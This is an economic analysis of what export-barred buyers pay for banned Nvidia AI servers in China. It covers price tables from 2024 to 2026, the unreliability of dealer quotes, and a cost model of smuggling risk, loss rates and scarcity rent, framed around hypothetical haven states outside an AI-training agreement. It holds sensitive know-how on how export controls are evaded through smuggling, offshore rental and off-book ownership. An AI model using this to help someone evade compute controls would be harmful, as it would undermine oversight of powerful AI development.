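# What buyers shut out of legal AI computing markets pay, and what a haven state could earn from them

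## What is the exclusion premium, and which buyers are shut out?

The exclusion premium is the extra price that a buyer pays for a restricted good, here mainly AI computing power, because law or sanctions bar that buyer from the ordinary market. Chinese firms pay it for American chips that the US government forbids companies to ship to them, Russian importers for sanctioned technology, and criminals for hosting from companies that ignore the law. If states agreed to limit the training of powerful AI systems, some state or firm outside the agreement might want to train anyway, and some country might offer to host the machines. That market does not exist yet, so we can only infer from today's restricted markets what the buyer would pay and how much of the money the host could keep.

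### Accelerators, servers and GPU-hours

An accelerator is a chip built for AI arithmetic, which is mostly multiplying very large tables of numbers. According to The Korea Times' *How China gets the Nvidia chips it needs to develop AI* (2026), the American company Nvidia first designed such chips to draw 3D scenes in video games. That is why they are called graphics processing units, or GPUs. Most of the grey-market prices quoted in 2026 are for machines built around Nvidia's B300. US regulators rate chips by total processing performance (TPP), which is twice the peak rate of multiply-and-add operations, in trillions per second, times the length in bits of each operation. The National Law Review, a legal news site, puts the B300 at about 54,000 and the older Nvidia H200 at 15,832, so by that measure one B300 equals between three and four H200s.

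Dealers quote prices for a B300 server, which holds eight B300 accelerators. Renters pay by the GPU-hour, the use of one accelerator for one hour, and a server running all day supplies 192 GPU-hours. In the United States, a GPU-hour on a B300 cost $7.19 in late November 2026, according to Freedom Bunker's *Nvidia B300 Servers Hit $3 Million In China's Grey Market* (2026), which credited a tracker called Liquid Compute. This figure is only a rough guide because it comes from a single tracker and appeared on a site that reposts other people's articles.

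Training sets a model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output. The computer runs a batch of text through the model, measures the prediction error, adjusts every parameter slightly to reduce it, and repeats. Training a leading model takes far more arithmetic than any single chip can handle. A run of 20 million GPU-hours, an illustrative round number, would take one accelerator about 2,280 years and one B300 server about 285. Ten thousand accelerators, in 1,250 servers, would finish in twelve weeks if they never had to wait for one another. In practice they do wait, because they must exchange results at every step, so developers want them close together on fast links. Buying servers one at a time from different dealers therefore doesn't give a buyer a training cluster.

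Estimates of the number of chips needed differ widely. Tom's Hardware's *Export-banned Nvidia Blackwell B300 servers are openly for sale in China* (2026) says a frontier-level model takes thousands of B300s. Nvidia spokesman John Rizzo said advanced AI systems usually need a hundred thousand chips or more, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese military has been acquiring Nvidia chips*. Rizzo was arguing that the Chinese military's purchases were too small to matter, which gave him a reason to pick a high number. Even the lower estimate means hundreds of servers, but grey-market prices are quoted for a single server.

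### Who is excluded, and by whose law

The main group of excluded buyers dates from 7 October 2022, when the US government restricted China's ability to buy advanced computing chips and to make its own. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls inside the US Commerce Department, tightened the rules in October 2023. The National Law Review explains that companies could then no longer ship advanced chips to a third country if the chips were "for an entity" with its headquarters in China or Macau, so a Chinese firm's subsidiary in Singapore was excluded along with its parent in Shenzhen.

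The remote-access rule of November 2026 applies a similar test to large-scale rental but excludes more nationalities, covering Macau and the 22 countries under a US arms embargo, including China, Russia and Iran. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026), a law firm's summary, also names Afghanistan, Belarus, Cuba, Iraq, Libya and North Korea. The rule's threshold equals the computing power of about 223 B300s, or 28 servers, so it covers anyone renting enough to train a leading model but may not affect small customers.

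State bodies are also shut out. Wirescreen, a business-intelligence company, reviewed about 3,800 Chinese procurement records for high-end chips and computing and found about 500 in which military units sought Nvidia hardware, according to Tom's Hardware.

American rules bind the seller and the shipper. Chinese law does not forbid the sale of these chips inside China, as The Insider, a Russian news site, noted in its report on a Washington Post investigation of November 2026. Dealers in Huaqiangbei, the electronics market in Shenzhen, quoted prices to the Post's reporters, and one said that Russians and Iranians had been buying Nvidia chips from him for four or five years. An excluded Chinese buyer breaks no law at home by buying them, but gives up Nvidia's service and support and takes on some risk of American sanctions.

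Exclusion can also be partial. BIS's *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026) announced that the bureau would consider licences for the H200 and similar chips case by case. One condition, set out in the Federal Register (2026), caps shipments of a product to China and Macau at half the volume sold for use in the United States. Washington then approved ten Chinese firms, but Beijing held up imports. AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026), a Reuters story, reported that about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong, while several large Chinese internet companies had obtained around 10,000 each. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* reported that Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips of the H200's generation to Chinese customers in the quarter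 to 25 October and afterwards stopped shipping them.

Chinese firms overpay for the B300 because of American law, but they overpay for the H200 at least partly because their own government wants them to rely less on American technology. The B300 premium is therefore a clearer measure of what foreign exclusion costs, and the worked example below uses that chip.

### The premium and its parts

The compliant price is what a permitted buyer pays for the same good at the same time. The exclusion premium is the gap between the two buyers' prices, as a percentage of the compliant price:

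exclusion premium = (excluded buyer's price − compliant price) ÷ compliant price

In April 2026, a B300 server cost about 7 million yuan ($1 million) in China and about $550,000 in the United States, according to a Reuters report carried by the Hong Kong newspaper The Standard. The premium was therefore about $450,000, or 82%. Spread over an assumed four years of continuous use, it adds about $1.60 per GPU-hour.

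Press reports often confuse ratios with premiums. Freedom Bunker wrote of a "premium" of 2.5 to 4 times when Chinese dealers were asking about $3 million for a server in November, but that is a ratio, and the premium as defined here is 150% to roughly 290%. The choice of compliant price matters even more. Freedom Bunker used American listings of $770,000 to $1.2 million. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, cited by The Insider, estimated $500,000 to $600,000 for a comparable server, which puts the premium on the same Chinese quotation at 400% to 500%. Configurations and hardware partners differ, and there is no public register of sale prices to show which compliant price is right.

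The definition also requires the goods to be the same, but diverted servers are slightly inferior to legally sold ones. Nvidia told Reuters that it provides no service or support for diverted systems. A buyer who pays 82% more for a machine without support therefore pays a premium of more than 82% on a like-for-like basis, though nobody has published a figure for the difference.

A buyer's willingness to pay is the most it would give before preferring the next best alternative. A firm that buys at $1 million is willing to pay at least that much, and possibly a good deal more. One alternative is Chinese-made accelerators, which are improving, though training on them can take more time and engineering, according to The Korea Times. Another is older Nvidia chips. One Shenzhen reseller with no B300s to offer had the H200, the H100 and the A100, a five-year-old design. A third is renting, which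 some companies turned to in April when servers became too expensive, The Standard reported. Given what they could rent, a server was worth less than $1 million to those companies. A Huaqiangbei dealer told the Post that demand becomes very low past a certain price.

Part of the premium covers the costs of extra handling, and part is risk compensation, which pays traders for the seizures, frauds, defaults and prosecutions they expect. The rest is scarcity rent, the profit that sellers collect only because they hold something excluded buyers cannot easily get elsewhere. The $450,000 premium of April 2026 contains all three, but the price alone is not enough to separate them. A premium of 82% could be nearly all rent if traders run little risk, or nearly all compensation if they expect to lose a large share of their shipments.

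### Havens and an agreement that does not exist

A haven is a state that hosts computing capacity for excluded buyers and does not enforce the restrictions on them. The haven rent is what its government and local firms keep after hosting costs and expected penalties. It is usually smaller than the scarcity rent, because foreigners may take a share. In an invented example, excluded customers pay $100 million above the compliant price for capacity in a haven, and extra costs and risks absorb $60 million, leaving a scarcity rent of $40 million. If a foreign owner of the data centre takes $30 million of that, the haven keeps $10 million, less its expected losses from retaliation by other states.

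Whether a host counts as a haven can be legally disputed. An investor quoted in The Korea Times described Nvidia chips standing in Malaysia "in full compliance while a customer in Shenzhen logs in". The National Law Review reports that the US government now considers supplying chips for such rental to have been a violation since 2023. A country could therefore have hosted excluded buyers in good faith for three years.

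News coverage up to the start of December 2026 shows no binding international limit on AI training, so a haven outside an AI agreement is hypothetical. Two recent proposals are nonbinding. On 23 November the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, asked member states to set up a framework for managing AI risks by the following year, with independent oversight, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks*. A week later OpenAI proposed industry-wide limits on how far AI may surpass human abilities, according to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026).

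Progress on narrower subjects has been slow. States that met in Geneva to discuss autonomous weapons agreed to two more years of talks but did not commit to binding rules, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026). Presidents Trump and Xi agreed in November that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI, but VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that the agreement is not in any written statement. Trump has also declared American opposition to "any form of globalist regulation" of AI.

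Prices under export controls would need adjusting before they could be applied to an agreement that limits training. Export controls restrict buyers by nationality, so an American firm may buy ten thousand B300s when a Chinese firm may not, and anyone can look up what the American firm pays. A training limit would instead restrict what buyers do with the chips. A training run above the limit would have no legal price if nobody could lawfully do one, and the nearest substitute would be the price of the same GPU-hours for permitted work.

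A widely joined agreement might close the third countries that excluded buyers now rely on, and so raise what they pay. But it might also leave accelerators idle and cheap. Something like this happened on a small scale after the remote-access rule, when a Goldman Sachs specialist cited by Freedom Bunker noticed an unusual number of used B300 systems for sale outside China.

### Three things a buyer may pay extra for

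An excluded buyer may be paying for scarce hardware, for a seller who asks no questions, or for distance from sanctions. One purchase can include all three, but the mix differs among the markets with known prices.

The price of smuggled Nvidia servers in China mostly reflects scarcity. Buyers want a particular machine, few are for sale, and Chinese law gives buyers little reason to hide. Reuters' sources in The Standard attributed the April price to tighter American curbs and strong demand from Chinese technology companies, and the term "scarcity premium" appears in the report. These prices, minus the traders' costs and compensation for risk, are therefore the best evidence of what scarcity alone is worth.

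A seller who asks no questions is worth most to buyers who could not pass an identity check. Legal suppliers of accelerators increasingly have to make such checks. Under the remote-access rule, an exporter should be able to show who a data centre's customers are and who owns them, and if the data centre declines to provide this information, the exporter is presumed to have known of a violation. Hosting sold to criminals gives the clearest evidence of what buyers pay a seller to ask no questions, because the servers are ordinary and the customer could rent the same machine elsewhere at the compliant price if willing to be identified and to obey the law.

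Buyers can distance themselves from sanctions by putting the purchase, title or contract in someone else's name. The Standard reports that many Chinese technology companies avoid holding Nvidia hardware on their own books for fear of American sanctions. An intermediary that owns the machines for them will want payment for taking on that risk. Russia's imports provide the best measure of this payment. Many of the goods are not scarce worldwide, so much of the extra that Russian buyers pay goes to firms in third countries willing to risk penalties themselves.

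Offshore rental is a mixed case because a Chinese firm that rents B300s abroad gets scarce hardware and keeps it off its books in one transaction. A haven outside an AI agreement would probably sell a mixture too, but estimating its price by adding the premiums from the separate markets would count some things twice. Part of the price of a smuggled server already pays the trader for the risk of prosecution, and a Russian importer's supplier sells some discretion along with the goods.

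## How much more do buyers in China pay for banned Nvidia servers?

At the end of 2025 a B300 server cost about a sixth more in China than in the United States. By late November 2026 dealers in Shenzhen were asking 2.5 to 6.5 times the American price, depending on which American price is used for comparison. The export ban alone can't explain the increase, because it had covered the B300 since Nvidia began shipping the chip in September 2025. Both the number of servers reaching China and demand from Chinese companies changed in 2026.

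### Prices from 2024 to November 2026

Earlier markups were much smaller. According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia H100 GPU black market prices drop in China*, dealers had at one point quoted more than 3 million yuan (over $420,000) for a server built on the H100, an older chip that Washington had also banned. That was about 50% above Nvidia's official price of $280,000 to $300,000. In 2024, supply improved and traders learned that a better chip, the H200, was coming soon. Holders of H100s rushed to sell, and the price fell to 2.7 or 2.8 million yuan, roughly 25% to 40% above the official price.

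Prices for Blackwell, the generation of chips that includes the B200 and B300, also fell at first. Early in 2025 a Blackwell server with eight processors cost over $600,000 in China, according to ARPU's *US Export Controls Fail to Stop Flow of Nvidia AI Chips*. By July traders were asking 3 to 3.5 million yuan ($420,000 to $490,000) for a rack of eight B200s, a markup of 50%, according to a Financial Times investigation relayed in DIGITIMES's *Nvidia's flagship chips pour into China via gray channels*. The DIGITIMES article also reported that over $1 billion worth of Nvidia's high-end chips had entered China in three months. The two servers may not have been the same model, but an influx that large would be expected to lower prices.

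Reuters published the first widely cited B300 prices on 30 April 2026. Its reporters, Pan, Mo and Chen (2026), spoke to four people in the industry, who put the Chinese price at about 4 million yuan late in 2025 and 7 million in April. Two of the four gave an American price of around $500,000 for the earlier date and $550,000 for the later one. At the reporters' exchange rate of 6.83 yuan to the dollar, the premium rose from about 17% to 86%. (Reuters rounded the April price to $1 million, which gives 82%.)

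In June the Financial Times found that the price had passed 8 million yuan, according to Tom's Hardware's *China black market Nvidia prices rocket in wake of smuggling crackdown*. The price then rose faster. *倒卖B300* (2026), an investigation by the Chinese business magazine Caijing, gives spot prices (for machines ready to hand over) of more than 15 million yuan in September and more than 17 million on 10 October. The Financial Times put the price for October as a whole at $2.8 million, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China*.

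In November a Shenzhen trader quoted Washington Post reporters 20 million yuan, and other stalls asked $3 million to $3.4 million, according to The Insider's *WP*. Three resellers told the South China Morning Post that the price had stayed around 22 million yuan for some weeks, Freedom Bunker reported.

The dollar figures below for 2024 and July 2025 come directly from the sources. Later prices are converted from yuan at 6.83 to the dollar up to June 2026 and at 6.7 from September, the rate 财经杂志 used in its conversions.

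| Date | Machine | Price in China | Compliant price | Ratio | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the 2024 fall | H100 server | over 3M yuan ($420,000) | $280,000–300,000 | 1.4–1.5 | Tom's Hardware |
| 2024, after the fall | H100 server | 2.7–2.8M yuan ($380,000–390,000) | $280,000–300,000 | 1.3–1.4 | Tom's Hardware |
| July 2025 | Rack of eight B200s | 3–3.5M yuan ($420,000–490,000) | $280,000–330,000, implied by the 50% markup | 1.5 | DIGITIMES |
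| Late 2025 | B300 server | 4M yuan ($590,000) | $500,000 | 1.2 | Pan and colleagues |
| April 2026 | B300 server | 7M yuan ($1.02M) | $550,000 | 1.9 | Pan and colleagues |
| June 2026 | B300 server | over 8M yuan ($1.17M) | nearly $400,000 | 2.9 | Tom's Hardware |
| September 2026 | B300 server | over 15M yuan ($2.2M) | $550,000 | 4.1 | 财经杂志 |
| 10 October 2026 | B300 server | over 17M yuan ($2.5M) | $550,000 | 4.6 | 财经杂志 |
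| October 2026 | B300 server | $2.8M | $600,000 | 4.7 | Tom's Hardware |
| November 2026 | B300 server | 20M yuan ($3.0M) | $500,000–600,000 | 5.0–6.0 | The Insider |
| Late November 2026 | B300 server | 22M yuan ($3.3M) | $770,000–1.2M | 2.7–4.3 | Freedom Bunker |

The two November prices in China are within 10% of each other, but the ratios of Chinese to American prices hardly overlap, almost entirely because the sources disagree about what the same server costs an American buyer.

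### The American price is in dispute, and it moved

Published American prices for a B300 server differ by a factor of three. Thubron's *Nvidia's banned AI servers are selling for $1.1 million*, citing the Financial Times, gives the lowest, around $400,000 in June for the DGX B300, Nvidia's own-brand version. Reuters' trade sources had said $550,000 two months earlier, which would give a ratio of 2.1, so the June ratio of 2.9 is probably too high. By November the Financial Times was using $600,000. The highest figures, $770,000 to $1.2 million, come from third-party listings cited by the South China Morning Post, which are also asking prices.

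Some of the spread is probably real, since configurations differ and a buyer of hundreds pays less per server than a buyer of one. A lawsuit has made one large contract public. XTX Markets, a British trading firm, agreed to buy 1,680 servers with Nvidia GPUs from Dell for about $549 million, or $327,000 each, according to 冀 (2026), in *最高45%！AI服务器签约后还要涨价，算力争夺战正在改写采购规则*, an article by the Chinese business outlet Yicai. The article doesn't name the GPU model, so this figure can't be used as a B300 price.

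The dispute shows that American and European buyers also faced rising prices. XTX had paid about $5 million extra to fix the price, but Dell then asked for another $62 million to $70 million, or 11% to 13%, because component prices had risen. 冀 also reported that the main server makers had asked some customers to pay more on orders signed months before, in some cases 25% to 45% more. The manufacturers hadn't commented. Memory was the main reason for the increases. TrendForce, a market research firm, calculated that contract prices for server memory rose 64% in the second half of 2025 and expected a further rise of about 270% over 2026.

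If April's $550,000 server rose by 25% to 45%, it would have cost about $690,000 to $800,000 in November, which reaches the bottom of the South China Morning Post's range. So the estimates of $500,000 to $600,000 may describe orders placed earlier in the year, while the listings describe what a new customer would have met in the autumn. The premium in November against each benchmark is:

| Compliant price | Where it comes from | Premium at $3.0M | Premium at $3.3M |
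|---|---|---|---|
| $400,000 | Financial Times, June | 650% | 725% |
| $500,000 | Low end of Kyle Chan's estimate, November | 500% | 560% |
| $550,000 | Reuters' sources, April; 财经杂志, October | 445% | 500% |
| $600,000 | Financial Times, November; high end of Chan's estimate | 400% | 450% |
| $770,000 | Cheapest listing, South China Morning Post | 290% | 330% |
| $1.2M | Dearest listing, South China Morning Post | 150% | 175% |

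The first row can be set aside because it compares a June price with a November one. Among the other rows, a compliant price of $600,000 to $800,000 best fits both the Financial Times' figure and the reported increases on signed orders, and it gives a premium of about 275% to 450%. This estimate is a judgement based on few sources, and it assumes that buyers paid what dealers asked.

Delivery times complicate the comparison. Lenovo's finance chief, Zheng Xiaoming, told Yicai that orders were queueing and that some customers who used to want 30 days to pay now offered the full price in advance to secure servers. A buyer paying the American list price may therefore have to wait, while the Shenzhen spot price is for a machine that is supposedly in a warehouse. Permitted buyers in a hurry would also pay extra, so that part of the gap isn't due to exclusion. But two of the South China Morning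 Post's resellers gave delivery times of several weeks or longer, so the 22 million yuan may not have bought immediate delivery either. The ideal benchmark would be the resale price of the used B300s that came on the market outside China after the remote-access rule, but no such price has been published.

### Why the price rose

Traders mostly attribute the price rise to American enforcement. In March 2026 US prosecutors charged a co-founder of Supermicro, a server maker that works closely with Nvidia. The Next Web's *Nvidia B300 servers sell for $1 million in China* (2026) traced the turning point to his arrest on 19 March, and Reuters' sources also linked the shortage to the case. Prices had been climbing since early in the year, so the arrest accelerated an existing rise. Investigations in Taiwan and Malaysia followed, and Tom's Hardware reported that Nvidia also cut its list of authorised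 buyers in Asia by more than half.

The remote-access rule of November probably affected server prices less than press accounts imply. A price of 17 million yuan on 10 October and the Financial Times' October figure of nearly 19 million yuan (at 6.7 to the dollar) both came before the rule. The later price of 22 million was about 17% above the Financial Times figure. Most of the year's increase therefore happened before the rule, though traders may have raised prices early because they expected it. After the rule, Nvidia asked manufacturing partners to stop shipping servers to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia, according to Hindustan Times' *Nvidia's restricted AI servers advertised for $3 million in China*. A trader quoted there expected existing supply to run out within two or three months.

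The biggest jump, from 8 million yuan in June to 15 million in September, is also the hardest to explain, because no event in those months compares with the March arrest. Speculation may be the cause. 财经杂志 found that restaurant owners, gold dealers, bitcoin miners and beauty-salon owners had crowded into the trade, many with little idea of what they were selling. Speculators hold servers off the market while they wait for a higher price, and they do so most when prices are already rising. No one has measured how many servers were held that way.

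Demand was also growing. Pan and colleagues cite a Morgan Stanley estimate that Chinese models' share of the world's token usage (the fragments of text that models read and write) rose from 5% to 32% in the year to March 2026. Three Chinese developers reported that their usage in February and March was six or seven times December's. Chinese chipmakers couldn't meet the demand. Tom's Hardware put the year's supply of Chinese-designed accelerators at up to 3.5 million, including about 1 million made abroad, and demand at well above 5 million. Many developers had also built their software on CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform, and moving it to Huawei's equivalent takes work.

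Beijing made the shortage worse by blocking legal substitutes. In January 2026 Chinese customs held up H200s that Washington had approved for export, and resellers were soon quoting about $330,000 for an H200 server, 50% above Nvidia's price for China, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese companies reportedly considering sourcing H200 chips from the black market* (2026). By the end of October the price was over $900,000. In May customs banned a gaming card that Nvidia had designed to comply with American rules, according to Tom's Hardware's *China banned Nvidia 5090D V2 while CEO Jensen Huang was in town* (2026). The card was sold for games and 3D graphics, but AI developers had been using it too.

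Only Washington bans the B300, but some of its premium in China comes from Beijing blocking H200 imports, because a company that can't get an H200 has more reason to bid for a B300. A state that wanted to train models outside an AI agreement would have little reason to block its own firms' imports, so its buyers wouldn't pay that part of the 2026 premium. There is no way to say how large that part is.

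### What buyers settle for when the B300 is too dear

In late 2025, a server built on Nvidia's A100, a chip launched in 2020, cost about 200,000 yuan in China. By June 2026, dealers were getting as much as 600,000 yuan for one, according to Financial Times reporting relayed by Tom's Hardware. Over the same period, the price of the newer B300 server rose from about 4 million yuan to 8 million. The A100 server's price rose faster, so a B300 server went from costing about 20 times as much as an A100 server to about 13 times as much.

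The tripling in the price of used A100 servers can't be turned into an exclusion premium, because there is no matching American price. Rising demand probably caused most of the increase, since the A100s on sale were largely stock already in the country. Much of that demand presumably came from companies that had given up on newer chips. Even the June price was below that of the first boom. In July 2023 a seller in Shanghai quoted 125,000 yuan for a single A100 card, according to The Straits Times' *Thriving underground market for high-end chips in China after US export ban*. At that price, eight cards would cost 1 million yuan without the rest of the server.

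Rents also suggest the June price of 600,000 yuan wasn't pure speculation. In October 2026 SMM, a price-reporting agency, found A100 servers renting for 34,000 to 36,000 yuan a month. At that rate, an owner could earn back the purchase price in about 17 months, before paying for electricity and space.

Prices of workstation and gaming cards rose too. The RTX 6000 Pro, a workstation card with 96 gigabytes of memory, went from about 50,000 yuan at the start of 2026 to as much as 130,000 by June, according to Thubron. Chinese companies bought more than a million of Nvidia's gaming and workstation cards during the year. They then ordered over six million RTX Pro 5500s, which American rules allow, although Nvidia could reportedly make only about three million in 2027. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent ordered theirs at about $11,400 a card.

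These substitutes are much better for running models than for training large ones. A B300 has about 3.4 times the memory of an RTX Pro 5500 and 5.7 times the memory bandwidth, and the 5500 lacks NVLink, Nvidia's fast connection between accelerators. SMM says the remaining buyers of A100s use them for running models and for small or medium training jobs. So the companies that switched to weaker chips in 2026 were probably buying capacity to serve customers. A buyer that wants to train a frontier model is less able to switch, and might keep bidding for B300s after other firms had stopped.

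### Can we trust the dealers' quotes?

Nearly all these prices come from traders who wouldn't give their names or whose claims no one could check. There are also fewer independent sources than articles. Tom's Hardware, The Insider and Dir.bg's *Американските санкции не спират търговията с чипове на Nvidia в Китай*, a Bulgarian article, all retell the Washington Post's visit to one Shenzhen market. Hindustan Times and World Journal's *中國網紅秀Nvidia禁售伺服器 喊價300萬元 比美國貴5倍* both retell a New York Post article, which repeated the Washington Post's top figure. The November prices therefore come from three newspapers' conversations with traders. Their figures are close, but traders in the same city may be repeating the going rate.

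Washington Post reporters saw RTX 5090 and RTX PRO 6000 cards in person but no B300 servers, and they couldn't confirm that the servers existed, according to Dir.bg. The Insider adds that traders show the servers only after prepayment. The New York Post couldn't verify the listings it found on Douyin, China's version of TikTok. A technology worker in Shenzhen told it that anyone on WeChat who claims to have stock is basically a middleman.

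Some banned servers certainly reach Chinese data centres. The Business Times' *Nvidia Blackwell chips turn up at China site tied to Alice Huang* reports that Bloomberg found the serial number of a rack of 72 Blackwell Ultra chips in documents that a company had submitted to Chinese regulators. The United States has never allowed chips of this type to be shipped to China without a licence. Bloomberg checked the serial number in a public warranty database and found a matching model. However, a dealer who quotes $3 million for such a machine may still have none to sell.

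#### Asking prices and completed sales

财经杂志 followed a trader it calls Zhou Zijie, who flew to Shenzhen in August to broker B300s. One evening he joined forty or fifty people outside a hotel where an owner of servers was said to be staying, and all of them turned out to be middlemen. He came closest to a deal on a single server in a warehouse, but the owner would sell it only to a buyer who also ordered eight more for later delivery. One would-be customer sent him fake screenshots of large bank transactions. After two months he hadn't sold anything.

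Stories like his make the quotes look less like market prices. A broker with no stock loses nothing by naming a high figure, and several brokers offering the same server can look like several sellers. Headline prices also leave out terms such as the eight extra machines. Traders with stock benefit when others expect prices to rise. That is a reason to discount the New York Post interviewee's prediction that a server could reach $4.5 million within two months.

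A signed contract gives a lower price than the brokers did. 财经杂志 saw one dated 8 September that priced a B300 server at 10.3 million yuan including tax, with delivery in four to eight weeks. Dealers' spot quotes that month were above 15 million. Buyers may have paid nearly 50% more to get the server immediately, especially since sellers often failed to deliver as promised. It is also possible that few spot sales happened at 15 million. The premium over $550,000 is about 180% at the contract price and roughly 310% at the spot price.

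One of the few figures for completed sales comes from Taiwanese prosecutors, who allege that one group made about $21 million on 74 B300 servers sent to customers in China, according to World Journal, or about $284,000 a server. Added to an American price of $550,000, that implies a Chinese price of at least about $830,000, within the range of 5.5 to 7 million yuan ($800,000 to $1.02 million) that 财经杂志's sources gave for April. The prosecutors announced the charges in August, so the sales may well have been made at around spring prices. This is only a rough check, since the group may have paid more or less than $550,000 and other firms may have taken a share.

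Public filings can also be used to check H200 server prices. In October 2025 a company in Hubei province filed plans to install 128 H200 servers for the state telecoms operator China Unicom, a project worth 307 million yuan, according to a news story on LexisNexis (2025). That is 2.4 million yuan a server, or about $350,000, and perhaps less if the total includes cabling or buildings. The Financial Times' account implies a price of about $300,000 at that time, and resellers were quoting $330,000 in January. The traders' figures were therefore about right in a calm market.

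#### Currency, tax and warranty

Careless currency conversion distorts several of the published ratios. Freedom Bunker converted 22 million yuan to $3 million, but at 6.7 yuan to the dollar it is $3.3 million. Tom's Hardware converted 600,000 yuan to both $82,000 and $67,000 in the same article, and at Reuters' rate it would be $88,000. Yuan figures are more reliable because traders quote prices in yuan.

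Few price quotes mention tax. Ordinary imports into mainland China carry 13% value-added tax, according to 财经杂志, which described a sale of other restricted servers that nearly failed because the seller would cover only 10%. If the late-2025 price of 4 million yuan included the full tax, the price before tax was about $518,000, only 4% above the American price. If a price of 22 million yuan included it, the tax would be 2.5 million yuan, or about $380,000, more than half the American price. Whether the tax counts as part of the premium depends on whether the buyer can reclaim it, as companies registered for the tax often can.

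The warranties and support that buyers get have also varied. In 2023 sellers in Shenzhen told The Straits Times' reporters that an A100 would probably come without a warranty, and one said that any guarantee would be the seller's own. By mid-2025 some B200 vendors were offering testing and after-sales support, according to DIGITIMES. A dealer's promise can replace part of the support Nvidia withholds, but the buyer has to rely on the dealer to honor it.

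## How much of the markup only covers the traders' costs and risks?

Traders' costs and risks could explain the whole April 2026 markup on a B300 server if about three in ten servers never reached their buyers. They probably explain less than half of the November markup, because they would explain all of it only if traders lost two-thirds to three-quarters of their servers. Nobody has published a loss rate, so both estimates depend on a model that economists built for illegal drugs and on the few sums that prosecutors and traders have made public.

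### How risk becomes a price

Peter Reuter and Mark Kleiman set out the model in *Risks and Prices* (1986). Caulkins and Reuter (2010) restate it in *How Drug Enforcement Affects Drug Prices*, arguing that dealers are in business to make money, so they pass the costs of enforcement on to their customers. If police seize a third of all drugs, dealers must ship 1.5 kilograms for every kilogram that customers use, and customers pay for the extra half-kilogram. Dealers also want to be paid for the risk of prison, much as miners earn more than construction workers who do similar work in safer places. A dealer who would demand $500,000 to serve a sentence and has a 50% chance of serving it needs an extra $250,000.

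In their breakdown of the 1990 retail price of cocaine, compensation for the risk of prison makes up 24% and compensation for the risk of violence 33%. Seizures make up 8% to 11%, and the wholesale price in Colombia only 1%.

In the simplest form of the model, traders earn no scarcity rent, because newcomers compete it away. Caulkins and MacCoun (2003), in *Limited Rationality and the Limits of Supply Reduction*, explain that selling drugs takes few special skills and little capital, so people keep entering the business until it pays no better than their alternatives, after allowing for the risks. Profits can be higher before a market has settled, and Caulkins and MacCoun suggest that American cocaine dealers may have been earning "supernormal" profits around 1980 for this reason.

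For a smuggled server, with scarcity rent as the remainder, the price is:

P = (1 + t) × [(C + F + J) ÷ (1 − s) + H + R]

P is the price in China including tax, t is the rate of value-added tax, and C is the purchase price abroad. F is the cost of having money tied up until delivery, and J is the money value of prison risk per server bought. The share of servers lost before delivery is s, and dividing by 1 − s spreads their cost over the servers that arrive. H is the cost of brokers, freight and staff, and R is the scarcity rent.

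### One B300 server under weak and strong enforcement

Some of these terms have published values, including the $550,000 American factory price and the 13% tax. Zhou Zijie, the would-be broker in 财经杂志's investigation, proposed a fee of 5,000 USDT (a cryptocurrency pegged to the dollar) for each server, and his backer agreed. A courier who brought two B300 servers, together worth over 10 million yuan, into China in the spring thought 10,000 yuan ($1,500) was a reasonable cut because a friend had told him they were worth 60,000 or 70,000 yuan each. The table allows $20,000 for all handling, which leaves room for freight and testing. It also assumes traders borrow at 20% a year for 12 weeks, the longest delivery time one supplier quoted in August.

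The 43% loss rate for strong enforcement comes from a Taiwanese case. In August 2026, prosecutors in Keelung indicted nine people over 130 B300 servers, of which 74 allegedly reached mainland China and 56 did not, according to Lianhe Zaobao's *串谋走私AI服务器至大陆 台起诉英伟达美超微员工等九人*. The 5% loss rate for weak enforcement is a guess. The table also assumes that nine people share the work on 130 servers, that each would want $2 million in return for going to prison, and that the chance of prison is 10% under weak enforcement and 50% under strong.

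| Term | Weak enforcement | Strong enforcement |
|---|---|---|
| Purchase price (C) | $550,000 | $550,000 |
| Money tied up for 12 weeks (F) | $25,000 | $25,000 |
| Prison risk per server bought (J) | $14,000 | $69,000 |
| Share of servers lost (s) | 5% | 43% |
| Cost per server delivered, (C + F + J) ÷ (1 − s) | $620,000 | $1,132,000 |
| Brokers, freight and staff (H) | $20,000 | $20,000 |
| Total before tax | $640,000 | $1,152,000 |
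| Total with 13% tax | $723,000 | $1,302,000 |

Traders who charged the amount in the last line would cover their costs and risks but earn no scarcity rent. Lost servers account for far more of that amount than the risk of prison does. The estimate for cocaine is the reverse. Caulkins and Reuter estimate that replacing seized drugs costs no more than about 20% of their retail price, even at the border of the country where they are sold. A B300 server's purchase price was more than half of its April price in China.

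The scarcity rent is the observed price minus the total before tax. The September contract price included tax, and the table treats the other prices as if they did too. If those other prices excluded tax, the rents were higher.

| Price in China, 2026 | Price before tax | Rent if enforcement is weak | Rent if enforcement is strong |
|---|---|---|---|
| April, 7M yuan | $907,000 | $267,000 | −$245,000 |
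| September, signed contract, 10.3M yuan | $1.36M | $720,000 | $208,000 |
| September, spot, 15M yuan | $1.98M | $1.34M | $829,000 |
| November, asking price, 20M yuan | $2.64M | $2.00M | $1.49M |

At April's price, traders who expected to lose servers on the Keelung scale would have been operating at a loss. Traders would have broken even if they lost 27% to 34% of their servers, depending on the risk of prison.

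### What the court cases show about margins and losses

The two traders in the Keelung case allegedly gained about $287,000 on each server delivered. At a purchase price of $550,000 per server, that would cover the loss of up to 34% of the servers they bought. Officials stopped 56 servers. If the traders had paid for these and recovered neither the servers nor the money, they would have lost about $31 million, more than the $21 million they allegedly gained. Prosecutors say a distributor advanced the purchase money, so some of that loss may have fallen on others.

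All 66 servers in the first two deliveries got through, but only 8 of the 64 in the third did. In March, a trader judging by experience would have put the risk of seizure close to zero and charged almost nothing for it. Indictments cover only groups that the authorities caught, so the 43% loss rate is probably well above the average for the trade.

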